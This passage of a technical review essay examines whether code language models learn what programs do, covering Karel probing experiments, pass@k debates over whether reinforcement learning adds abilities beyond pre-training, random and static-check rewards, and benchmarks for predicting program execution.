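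The argument's main weakness is that it mostly concerns validity. The summing function with the wrong bound is valid Python and passes any type checker. Tests would catch the error, and Zhao counts them among the tools that keep text and goal aligned. But Zhao also says that testing can expose errors but never confirm correctness, and that statistical prediction cannot guarantee that a program is correct. So the argument gives a good reason to expect models to write working code, and a weaker one to expect them to know what the code does.

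Impossibility results don't rule out success on the programs people usually write. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually halts, but according to Zhao, automated tools decided this for all 2,057 programs in the termination part of a 2025 verification contest, and language models have come close to their accuracy. People write programs with conventional loops and predictable recursion, which are far easier to judge than the worst case. The theorem of Merrill and colleagues, which involves infinitely many candidate languages, also concerns a worst case.

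Ordinary code makes it harder to establish whether next-token prediction teaches models what programs do, because nobody knows exactly what the training corpus contains. An experimenter can avoid this problem by creating the whole corpus.

### The Karel experiment

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, did so with Karel, a teaching language from Stanford in which short programs steer a robot. The robot moves on an 8 by 8 grid, where some spaces contain obstacles or markers. Karel has five commands: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. If an obstacle is in the way, `move` does nothing.

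Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands. They ran each one on five random grids and wrote the results as text, with one token per grid space. Each training example consists of the five input grids and their output grids, followed by the program. The text omits the intermediate grids that the program produces between input and output.

They then trained a model with 350 million parameters from scratch, using only next-token prediction, for about 2.5 billion tokens, or nearly six passes through the data. To test it, they gave it the grids for 10,000 new problems and had it write the programs, allowing only tokens that kept each program well-formed. A program counted as correct if it produced the right output for all five inputs. By the end of training, 92.4% of the model's programs were correct.

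Training went through three phases. In the first half, the model's output was mostly repetitive, and about 10% of its programs were correct. At one point it produced the same nine `pickMarker` commands for every problem. Between 50% and 75% of the way through, its programs became much more varied and it got better at predicting the reference programs, but the share of correct programs rose only to 25%. In the last quarter, that share rose from 25% to over 90%, although the variety of the programs stayed about the same and the predictions of the reference programs improved no faster than before. Jin and Rinard call the second phase syntax acquisition and the third semantics acquisition.

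The model also began to write shorter programs than the ones it had trained on. The randomly generated training programs contained wasted steps, such as a left turn followed by a right turn, which no model could predict from the grids. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that the model's programs were shorter partly because it always chose the most probable token, but they also became increasingly correct. The model was evidently doing something other than imitating typical programs.

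To find out what the model was doing, Jin and Rinard used probes, small classifiers used to predict a property from a model's internal states. They recorded those states while the model was writing and ran the unfinished programs on the input grids to find out where the robot would be. A probe then had to infer from the internal state which direction the robot was facing, where it was relative to its start, and whether there was an obstacle in front of it. The probe had to describe the robot after a command that the model was about to write, which made the task slightly harder.

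The score is the geometric mean of the accuracies for the three properties. At the end of training, it was 63.2 for a linear probe, 79.1 for a small one-layer neural network and 82.3 for a two-layer one. During the second half of training, these scores and the share of correct programs rose together (R² between 0.82 and 0.90).

Memorized grids from the training data probably don't fully explain the probe's accuracy. Every training program had at least six commands, so the model never saw the output of a shorter one. Yet the one-layer probe found the robot's position after a single command in 92.9% of cases and after five commands in 74.9%. A six-command program with a canceling pair of turns ends where a four-command program ends, so memory could help a little, but only if the model had learned that the turns cancel. Jin and Rinard did find signs of some recall, especially for direction,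 where the one-layer probe was most accurate after exactly six commands.

They also report that the internal states contain information about commands the model has not yet written, but this evidence is thin. For predictions two commands ahead, the two-layer probe scored 77.3, while a baseline that assumed no change from the true current state scored 75.6. The one-layer probe scored 72.5, below the baseline.

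### Did the probe do the work?

A probe is a trained model, and Jin and Rinard trained theirs on the true positions of the robot. The language model might have stored only the input grids and the list of commands, leaving the probe to learn what the commands do. In that case, the probe could reach the same scores even if the language model had learned no semantics.

Jin and Rinard tested this by changing what the commands mean. They kept the programs and the recorded internal states, reran the programs under the new meanings, and trained new probes to recover the new positions. They used two sets of meanings:

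| Command | Original meaning | Turns swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pickMarker` | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| `putMarker` | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| `turnRight` | turn right | turn left | move |
| `turnLeft` | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| `move` | move | move | turn left |

Under the original command meanings, a robot that faces north and executes `turnRight`, `move` ends up one space east, facing east. With the turns swapped, it ends up one space west, facing west. With all commands reassigned, it ends up one space north, facing west. If the model's internal state is just a list of commands, a new probe should be able to learn either altered set of meanings about as well as the original. But if the internal state already encodes "one space east, facing east", the new probe has to undo that encoding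 first, so it should do worse.

The new probes did do worse:

| Probe | Original meaning | Turns swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| one layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| two layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The small loss with swapped turns fits the idea that the model encodes the robot's state, since a probe can often get the swapped path by reflecting the original one. The larger loss with all commands reassigned also fits, because no simple reflection converts those paths. The most powerful probe lost the least under full reassignment, as expected if it could do more of the conversion itself.

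The control is clever, but part of the loss could come from a harder task. With the original meanings, the two marker commands don't change the robot's position or direction. Once all commands are reassigned, every command turns or moves the robot, so even a probe that worked from a bare list of commands would have more to track. Swapping the turns avoids this problem, but the one-layer probe then loses only 2.3 points. In a further experiment, Jin and Rinard blanked out the output grids and forced the model through the reference programs. The small loss disappeared, with the one-layer probe scoring 62.3 for both the original and the swapped turns. With all commands reassigned, it scored 50.2.

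The timing of the gaps is better evidence. The gaps between the original and the changed meanings were close to zero in the middle phase of training, and they grew as the model learned to write correct programs. If reassigned commands were simply harder to interpret, there should have been some gap once the model was writing varied programs. For the two-layer probe under full reassignment, though, the relation between the gap and the share of correct programs was not statistically significant.

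The most reasonable reading is that the model's internal states encode something about where the robot is, probably alongside a record of the commands. Jin and Rinard claim roughly this when they say that a significant part of the probe's score cannot come from the probe alone. Rinard has said the experiments were not designed to show whether the model uses this information to choose its commands. One way to find out is to edit the internal state and see whether the output changes accordingly. Jin and Rinard cite such an experiment on the board game Othello, in which a model then chose moves that fitted the edited board.

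### What "text only" means

Jin and Rinard tested the hypothesis that a code model trained only to predict the next token does not model the semantics of the language, and concluded that the hypothesis is false. Someone who holds the opposing view can accept the results but reject this conclusion, because each program in the training text came after five examples of its true behavior, which Jin and Rinard had obtained by running it. Bender and Koller imagined a learner without such examples, and had already made a partial exception for unit tests.

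The dispute depends on two uses of the word "text". Jin and Rinard count whatever the model receives as a sequence of tokens as text. A 2023 abstract of their work, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs*, claims that language models can learn meaning from next-token prediction on text and describes the input-output examples as textual. Bender and Koller care whether the tokens provide a link to something outside the language. Output grids provide such a link, even when they are written as text.

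On Bender and Koller's definition, the experiment does not challenge their claim about models trained on code alone, but it does count against their condition that a developer would have to equip the model to identify and interpret tests. Jin and Rinard used an off-the-shelf design and gave the model no indication of which tokens were inputs or outputs, or how the program related to them.

The experiment also shows little about how much a model learns from ordinary code, because the Karel corpus is about as favorable to learning semantics as a corpus can be. The ten grids in each example take 640 tokens, while the program has at most ten commands. The commands are random, so there are no idioms or variable names to learn. If all five commands are equally likely at each step, a model that ignores the grids cannot get its loss below ln 5 (about 1.61) per command. A model can do better only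 by relating the commands to the changes in the grids.

Without the grids, a model would learn nothing from random programs about what the commands do. It might learn a little from programs written by people. People seldom write `turnLeft` directly before `turnRight`, because the two cancel out, so a model could learn that the pair is rare. It still could not infer from this that the commands turn anything.

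Some corpora contain far more information about execution than Karel's. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a model trained by next-token prediction on execution traces of random programs in MicroPy, a small language. The model then executed human-written programs it had never seen, with every token correct. Its training traces included the intermediate steps that Jin and Rinard left out. Both experiments show that next-token prediction can teach semantics when the text contains enough semantic information. The *CodeAlchemy* project added more of this information to ordinary code by rewriting each program to report its state at 15 to 25 points.

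MIT News reported in 2024 that the Karel results suggest language models "may develop their own understanding of reality". That claim goes well beyond the results, which came from robot programs without loops or branches. In such a program, each command runs exactly once and in order. Even the summing function requires more, because how many times its loop runs depends on the input.

### Other small models

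A probe can also fail on a model that does its task well. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) examined a model on programs that assign digits and other variables to single-letter names, such as `a = 3` followed by `b = a`. The model performed strongly, so the researchers expected its internal state at the end of each line to hold a table of all the variables, and they trained linear probes to read it. The best probe got 30.87% of the assigned values right and recovered the complete table in 8.90% of cases.

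They then replaced individual components' contributions with those the same components made on a different program, and observed how the answer changed. This revealed how specific information moves through the network. A model that only has to report one variable can trace the chain of assignments back from it without tracking the others. The result also calls for caution in interpreting the Karel probes, because a low score may mean that the information is somewhere else, and a high score shows only that a probe can extract it.

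Another approach is to test whether a model can write programs unlike those it trained on. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) generated about 7 million small arithmetic programs, which combine an input x with up to six operations such as addition, sine or square root. They trained models with 2 to 8 layers from scratch to take 1,000 input-output pairs and write a program that reproduces them all. Because they had listed all the programs, they could measure how far each test problem was from the training data.

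They measured distance in two ways, by the shape of the program's graph and by the structure of its code. For each measure, they trained a model on programs from the inner 80% of the collection, then tested it on other inner programs and on the outer 20%. Pass@1 stayed at 13.1% on new graph shapes but fell from 18.8% to 13.0% on new code structures, a relative loss of about 30%. Larger models did better overall, but the gap for new structures persisted.

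The result for new behavior is good evidence that the models learned something about what the operations compute, since they had to combine familiar operations to match graphs outside the range they had seen. The result for new structures suggests that this knowledge does not let them combine the operations freely, though the outer programs may just be harder.

Voigt and colleagues lean toward a more skeptical reading and call the models' generalization "fuzzy behavioral retrieval", mainly because when test problems came from a different distribution, the solved problems were closer to the training data, on average, than the failed ones. On the most evenly covered test set, however, solved and failed problems were equally close. The models also had to answer without intermediate reasoning and failed most problems of every kind on the first attempt, so these experiments provide little evidence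 about the limits of larger models.

### Accurate answers from a flawed internal model

Good performance can also hide gaps in what a model has learned. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, studied a restricted kind of transformer whose learned computation can be translated into readable Python. On a counting task, one such program got 100% on the sampled tests but failed on another input that used only symbols and lengths allowed during training. Its code showed that it counted correctly, but the number it needed was missing from its list of possible answers. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, the retrained models passed on every input in the permitted range.

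In that case the counting was sound. A worse possibility is that the internal model contradicts itself. In Karel, three right turns have the same effect as one left turn. A model could handle each turn correctly in most contexts and still get the robot's direction wrong after three right turns in a row. If all commands are equally likely, only about 4% of random eight-command programs contain such a sequence. A model that writes its own programs can also avoid the problem by using `turnLeft` instead, so the flaw might not cause any wrong answers.

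The flaw would show up when the model had to follow someone else's program. In a related comparison, Jin and Rinard forced the model to continue with the commands of the reference programs instead of its own. At the end of training, the probes recovered the robot's state less accurately from these programs than from the model's own. This could happen even if the model's picture of the robot was consistent, because the probes had to describe the robot after the next command, and a random command is hard to anticipate. A more direct test would compare the model's internal states after `turnLeft` and after three right turns, to see whether they encode the same position and direction for the robot.

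## The view that later training selects what the model already has

If a model can learn to write correct programs from published text, later training may add less than its results suggest. On this third view, pre-training supplies the ability, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mainly make the model use it more often. A test-based reward would work by selecting good programs from those the model already writes. The information the reward carries about programs would therefore matter less than people who want better training signals suppose.

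The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives the view some support. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write one step of GRPO in a simplified form:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid h) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid h)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, \tilde{A}(h, a)\big)$$

Here π(a | h) is the probability of token a after the text h, and η is the step size. The term Ã(h, a) adds up the advantages of the sampled programs that have this token at this point, with extra weight for rare tokens. The step therefore rescales probabilities the model already has. If none of the sampled summing functions contains the `+1`, nothing in the step favors it.

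A real network, though, computes the probabilities for all contexts with the same parameters rather than storing each one separately, so learning the right bound in one function can change how it writes others. Small selections can also add up to something new. Suppose a program takes ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, independently. It will write the whole program correctly once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter programs raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will succeed in 35% of its attempts. Before that training, it could already write each step but had almost no chance of writing the whole program, so the claim that training "only selects" is much harder to defend for whole programs than for steps.

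### Counting what a model can reach

Researchers usually test this view by sampling many attempts from the model as it was before reward training. A model that solves a problem once in 100 tries on average has a pass@1 of 1% on that problem, but its probability of at least one success in 256 independent tries is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If reward training raises its pass@1 to 60%, the improvement is large and useful, but the model could already solve the problem given enough tries.

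To estimate pass@k, an evaluator draws n programs for each problem, where n is at least k, and counts the number c that pass. The estimate, which comes from the Codex paper, is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the problems. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k programs that contain only failures. In the earlier GRPO example, two of eight summing functions passed. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of them contain only failures, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%. A simpler method is to put the observed pass rate of 25% into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. That gives only 68% here, and it is too low on average.

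The measure stops being informative if k is large enough, because even random tokens will eventually form a correct program. Results at a few hundred attempts are more meaningful, since chance alone would almost never produce a correct program in so few.

### Starting models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reward training. Most of their experiments used mathematics problems, where the reward is 1 for a correct final answer. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model beat its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts.

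In one run, they followed a 7-billion-parameter model through GRPO training on 2,000 mathematics problems:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Pass@1 can rise while pass@256 falls. For example, a model might solve problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 1% before training, then A in 60% and B in none afterwards. Its average pass@1 would rise from 10.5% to 30%, while its average pass@256 would fall from about 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues think something like this happens because training makes the model's outputs less varied.

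The evidence that reinforcement learning lowers pass@256 is less consistent than the evidence that it doesn't raise it. The paper also compared six reinforcement-learning algorithms on the same new problems. Their final pass@256 scores ranged from 67.0 to 69.7, and three of the six were slightly above the base model's 69.1.

The main code experiment used Code-R1, a model trained with test-based rewards on 12,000 programming problems. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, the training raised the single-attempt success rate (pass@1) from 23.8% to 28.1%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the starting model solved about 50% of the problems and Code-R1 solved 42.8%. For a stretch of about 50 problems, Yue and colleagues list which ones each model solved. Both solved 19, the starting model alone solved four, and Code-R1 alone solved one.

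Code is a better test than mathematics in one respect, because a model can guess a numerical answer but a program seldom passes a whole set of tests by luck. However, the developers of the starting model had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions, which is common in open code projects because reinforcement learning directly on a base model tends to be unstable. The code result therefore shows that test-based rewards added little to the range of problems an already fine-tuned model could solve, but it doesn't show how much of that range came from pre-training.

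Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that all the reasoning paths of the trained models already exist in their base models. The direct evidence for this is thin because it comes from only two mathematics problems, with 16 answers each. On those problems, the base model assigned the trained model's answers probabilities typical of its own more probable answers.

### Replies to the pass@k results

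One reply is that a large k overstates base models' ability in mathematics, since a model with 256 attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which scores the chain of thought as well as the answer, and argues that reward training implicitly promotes correct reasoning.

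Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in a set of school mathematics problems. The base model solved 25 of these questions and gave sound reasoning at least once on 24. The trained model also solved 25, with sound reasoning on 23. So lucky guesses do not explain the result on that set. The sample is small, however, and the objection is stronger for harder problems with short numerical answers. It hardly applies to code, where the tests run the program itself.

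A second reply is that the training was too short or of the wrong kind. *AuXSpec* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Liu and colleagues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of solvable problems most where the starting model is weak. Its own experiment, which is closer to programming than most in this literature, trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write specifications as conditions that a computer can execute, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. With 256 attempts, the reward-trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and the fine-tuned one 85.7%. The reward-trained model solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned model did not, and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved. The gap of 10.6 points was down from 13.0 with 128 attempts, partly because the reward-trained model had few problems left to solve. This is still the clearest result here against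 the general claim that reward training never expands the set of problems a model can solve.

The effect may also depend on what came before the reward training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a model still in pre-training and tested it on school mathematics. Both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. When the researchers fine-tuned the same model first, reinforcement learning only made answers it could already give more frequent. Yue and colleagues' code experiments started from fine-tuned models, so they may understate what test-based rewards can add. Their mathematics experiments started from base models, which still outperformed the reward-trained models at pass@k, but sometimes only when k was larger than 32.

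Longer tasks may leave more room for new combinations. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to find information over many steps. After three rounds, the trained model's best result in two attempts was better than the starting model's best in sixteen. The task was not coding, and in mathematics base models needed many more than sixteen attempts to overtake trained ones. But the result fits the ten-step example, in which making each step more reliable makes a whole solution feasible.

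*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) gives some direct evidence about steps. It compares 20 reward-trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, and divides the gain in pass@1 into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from reaching an answer before the token limit, "reliability" is the gain from being right more often, and "reach" counts problems that one model solved and the other got wrong in all eight tries. Reach contributed little, and the starting models closed most of the finishing gap when given more tokens. The paper also examines 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved. In a random sample of apparently new steps that a human confirmed, nine out of ten also appeared somewhere in the starting model's attempts.

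Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept that ordinary reward training can do little with problems on which every attempt fails. To address this, they have a stronger model write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the student model can solve. They fine-tune the student on these solutions, continue with GRPO, and repeat the cycle three times. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this method raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5.

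This only partly answers the selection view, despite the paper's title, because the new solutions came from the stronger model's text and the reward then made them more frequent. Yue and colleagues also found that a model fine-tuned on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, outperformed its base model at every k. Both results are consistent with the idea that text introduces new methods and rewards make them reliable.

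### Rewards that carry no information about correctness

If a reward only makes a model use its existing abilities more often, it might help even when it is wrong. Shao, Li and colleagues tested this on mathematics in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), they found that Qwen2.5-Math, a model specialized for mathematics, improved when it was rewarded for the format of its answers, for wrong answers, or at random. Other model families benefited less consistently.

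These rewards differ in how much information they carry about correctness. A procedure that rewards wrong answers must identify which answers are wrong, so its rewards still depend on correctness. Mao and colleagues prove that if each reward is an independent coin toss, it carries no information about whether the answer was right. Replacing the answer key with any other would leave the distribution of training runs unchanged.

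Random rewards give positive and negative advantages equally often, so their direct effects should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues suspected that the gains came from clipping, a part of GRPO that removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a certain factor in one update. If the factor is 1.2, a token with probability 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with probability 0.01 can gain only 0.002. That would favor whatever the model already tends to write. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* derives a bound on this effect and argues that the effect is not a meaningful learning signal. It also reports gains from random rewards in two other model families, Llama and QwQ.

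Some researchers suspect that the models had seen the test questions, in which case training could make them better at recalling memorized answers without making them better at mathematics. According to Mao and colleagues, Wu and colleagues found signs that Qwen2.5's training data contained benchmark problems, so they built a generator of new arithmetic problems. On these problems, correct rewards produced sustained gains, while random and wrong rewards did not.

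*Exploration vs Exploitation* describes experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. They attribute the reported gains from random rewards to details of the algorithms and to how the models were scored.

### Identical samples, different models

Mao and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on synthetic arithmetic problems, which makes memorized answers an unlikely explanation. They took two versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish its intermediate states. One came from the end of its main pre-training, after about 3.9 trillion tokens. The other had trained on 5 billion more tokens from mid-training, a later phase with a curated, more task-focused mixture of text. Each version produced a set of answers, and the researchers assigned random rewards to them. They then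 trained both versions on exactly the same answers and rewards, in 16 paired runs for each set:

| Source of the answers | Model trained | Accuracy before | Average gain (points) | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| earlier version | earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| earlier version | later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| later version | earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| later version | later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

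Since the training material was identical within each pair, the difference must come from the models. In one run, the later version reached 80% accuracy after training on answers written by a model with 2.5% accuracy. This is strong evidence that the state of the model matters as well as the signal.

This result is weaker evidence that random rewards are a useful way to train. The average gains are far smaller than those in the best runs, and finding the best run requires the correct answers. Some of the improvement may also come from models learning to stop after the first answer, not from better arithmetic. Before training, some models answered the question and then continued with another one, and the scoring program could pick up a number from the continuation. For one version of the related model OLMo-3, cutting off the output after the first answer raised the untrained score from 15.5%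 to 53%.

The same study includes an experiment on short Python problems from a benchmark called MBPP, where the true reward came from running tests. Eight versions of the model from the main pre-training phase were each trained once with this reward. Seven of them scored 0.5% or below afterward, and the eighth scored 11%. With four versions from after mid-training began, the same reward worked in all 16 runs, which ended between 16.5% and 27.0%. Three of those four versions had scored 0% before the reward training.

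This is probably the best evidence from code for the selection view. The reward was the same before and after mid-training, but it became effective only after the model had trained on a small amount of additional text. That text may have improved the model's programming, or it may only have taught the model to present a program in a form that the tests could run. MBPP is also an old public benchmark, so the text may have included some of its problems.

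The code results also show that the accuracy of the reward matters. Test-based rewards reliably improved models that were ready to improve, while random rewards did so only occasionally. With random rewards, only three of 32 runs on the mid-trained versions ended above 10%. The average score across individual runs was 2.4% with random rewards and 22.0% with test-based ones.

### When a static check beats running the tests

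Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, compared rewards that are neither random nor a direct measure of correctness. They worked with diffusion code models, which start from a fully masked program and fill it in over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. One reward came from running tests. Another came from Pylint, a static checker that reads a Python program without running it and looks for problems such as undefined names, unreachable code and poor style. For the model DiffuCoder, trained on hard problems, the scores were:

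| What the reward checks | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| tests | 53.9 | 14.9 |
| whether the output contains any code | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| whether the code parses | 52.0 | 7.3 |
| Pylint score | 67.1 | 15.5 |
| similarity to a reference solution | 65.7 | 13.8 |

Pylint has no access to the specification and would give the summing function the same score with either bound, so its success cannot mean that it gives better information about correctness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that the model solved so few of the training problems that the test reward stayed near zero, even with ten attempts at each. Pylint gives partial scores, so it can still distinguish two programs that both fail the tests.

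A further experiment supports this explanation. During training, the model received a random quarter of the reference solution and had to fill in the rest, which makes success more likely. With these hints, the test reward led to scores of 68.1 on HumanEval and 16.3 on LiveCodeBench, both slightly better than the static check without hints. The hints also gave the model pieces of correct programs, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of more frequent rewards. But it suggests that tests did badly because they gave too little signal, rather than because correctness was the wrong thing to reward.

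Rewarding any code at all produced most of the HumanEval gain over tests, which fits the idea that the ability was already there. The metric probably exaggerates the difference, though. A problem counted as solved only if three independent attempts all passed, which favors rewards that make a model more consistent. If every problem were equally difficult, a rise from 53.9% to 67.1% would mean that the success rate for a single attempt rose from about 81% to 88%.

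Rewarding code that parses worked much worse than rewarding the mere presence of code, even though parsing is the stricter requirement. This is hard to explain by how much information each reward gives. The static check's advantage over tests was also only 0.6 points on LiveCodeBench and, for a second model, Dream-Coder, 1.8 points on HumanEval. The results give good reason to worry about rewards that are almost always zero, but they are weak evidence for replacing tests with a style checker.

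### Fine-tuning on solutions that may be wrong

The same issue arises when the signal is a collection of worked solutions. NVIDIA's OpenCodeReasoning project (2025) fine-tuned models on solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1 and found that discarding solutions that failed tests lowered benchmark scores. The project therefore prioritized a wide range of problems over verified solutions.

Filtering also changes the mix of problems, so this result doesn't show that wrong solutions teach as well as right ones. Suppose a collection has one solution for each of 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and that 90% of the easy solutions and 20% of the hard ones are correct. The filter leaves 90 easy and 20 hard examples, so the share of hard problems falls from 50% to 18%. Losing those hard problems may hurt the model more than removing the errors helps it. A wrong solution can also contain a sound plan and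 fail because of one incorrect bound. To measure the effect of correctness alone, an experimenter would have to keep the problems and the number of examples fixed and change only whether the solutions are right.

Mao and colleagues report a more extreme case for arithmetic. They compared fine-tuning on complete solutions with fine-tuning on solutions with the numbers masked, which kept only the wording and structure. Complete solutions became effective earlier in OLMo-2's development, while masked ones had their strongest effect later. A model that can already do the arithmetic may benefit from seeing only how a solution is laid out. The comparison is rough because the researchers could recover only the best scores from an older figure and had not matched the amounts of training. No such result exists here for code, where removing the numbers from `range(1, n+1)` would also remove the part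 the programmer got wrong.

### Where the ability came from

The selection view explains why a reward can work without describing what a program does, but it doesn't explain how the model became able to write correct programs. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts may have worked out what the code does, or it may have combined familiar pieces until one version passed. Pass@k counts both as successes. Explaining the ability also requires an account of what models learn from text, and the selection view is compatible with very different accounts.

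This view also does not predict which models will benefit from random rewards. Mao and colleagues introduce the term "reachability" for how far a model can improve under a given kind of training, but they measure it by doing the training, so the term describes the difference between models without explaining it. More pre-training is not enough to explain the difference either. Across the twelve mid-training versions of OLMo-2 that they tested on arithmetic, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Only three versions gained more than 10 points, and the version with the most training was not one of them. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may come from something as shallow as a better way of choosing outputs, and they suggest measuring pass@k before and after random-reward training to find out.

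## Do models trained on ordinary code track what programs do?

Pass rates alone can't show whether a model knows what its programs do. With small models, researchers can control the whole training corpus and look for the program's state inside the network, as Jin and Rinard did with Karel programs. Outsiders can't control the training text of full-size models, so most of the evidence comes from behavioral tests. Researchers ask a model what a program does, then make the execution longer, change the rules of the language, or ask whether a second program does the same thing.

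### Short functions

Gu and colleagues built the output-prediction test CRUXEval from functions written by Code Llama 34B (2023). They gave the model the name of a Python library function, such as `str.zfill`, and had it write a new function that used the library function, along with five test inputs. Repeating this for 69 library functions produced 102,000 candidates. They ran these to record the true outputs and kept only functions of 75 to 300 characters with no imports, randomness or floating-point arithmetic. CRUXEval's 800 problems are a random sample of the remaining candidates.

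Functions made this way seldom do anything useful, so a model can't easily guess the output from the function's purpose. Here is one of them, slightly rewritten:

```python
def extend(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    for k in range(1 - n, 0):
        xs.append(xs[k])
    return xs
```

A negative index counts from the end of the list. For the input [2, 6, 1, 3, 1], `k` runs from −4 to −1, and the first pass appends 6. The list now has six elements, so `xs[-3]` changes from 1 to 3. The function returns [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 3, 6, 6].

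GPT-4 (2023) answered [2, 6, 1, 3, 1, 6, 1, 3, 1], which is what the function would return if the indices kept referring to the original list. The answer is consistent with a correct reading of the loop bounds, negative indices and `append`. Its only error is ignoring how each append affects the next lookup.

GPT-4 scored 63% on all 800 problems when it had to answer immediately and 81% when it could write out its reasoning first. Writing out the steps gave it no new information about Python, so for some of the problems it missed when answering immediately, it probably had the rules it needed but couldn't apply them all at once. The trace-trained CWM (2025) scored 94.3%, so tests on short functions now show little about where strong models fail.

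### Longer executions

The October 2026 study *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* uses 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to programming contest problems. Each of its 400 cases has four questions to answer without running the code. Two ask for the program's final output, one for an input that leads to a short execution and one for an input that leads to a longer one. The other two ask for the values of several variables during the longer execution, at a point inside a loop and just after the loop ends.

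| Model (2026) and setting | Output, shorter run | Output, longer run | State inside the loop | State after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal reasoning | 46.2 | 32.5 | 7.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high reasoning | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, no reasoning | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, high reasoning | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
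| Qwen3.8 27B, high reasoning | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |

These percentages count missing responses as wrong. In the Python cases, when the same program had the longer input instead of the shorter one, the four high-reasoning settings went from a right answer to a wrong one 339 times and from wrong to right only 26 times.

Models may do worse on longer executions even if they know every rule of the language. Suppose a model carries out each pass through a loop correctly 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete five passes without a mistake 99.5% of the time, but 1,002 passes only 37% of the time.

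Longer inputs can also send the program down other branches and produce larger numbers and longer answers, so the researchers say that the gap does not isolate the effect of length. When they adjusted for the model, the kind of question and the size of the program's state, doubling the number of execution steps raised the odds of an error by an estimated 5%, with a confidence interval that included 0%. But the kind of question already separates the shorter runs from the longer ones, so adjusting for it may remove much of the effect of run length.

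A right answer on a long run doesn't prove that the model followed every step, either. One of the contest programs reads a string of zeros and ones and updates a running total after each character. Rewritten more compactly, its loop is:

```python
for char in text:
    if char == "0":
        zeros, ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        zeros, ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += ones
```

All the counters start at 0. The longer input repeats "01" 501 times, so the loop runs 1,002 times. The total is 2 after one pair of characters, 6 after two and 12 after three. After k pairs it is k(k+1), so the final answer is 501 × 502, or 251,502. A model that finds this pattern can skip almost the whole execution. Finding the formula still requires working out what the loop does, but that is a different skill from tracking state for 1,002 passes.

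The hardest cases came from a single routine in NetworkX, a Python library for working with graphs. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of the 120 questions about it, and none of the 60 about intermediate states. No other setting answered any. One routine can't represent library code in general, but this result shows that the 93% score on shorter contest runs doesn't carry over to all the code people write.

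### Programs in which "+" subtracts

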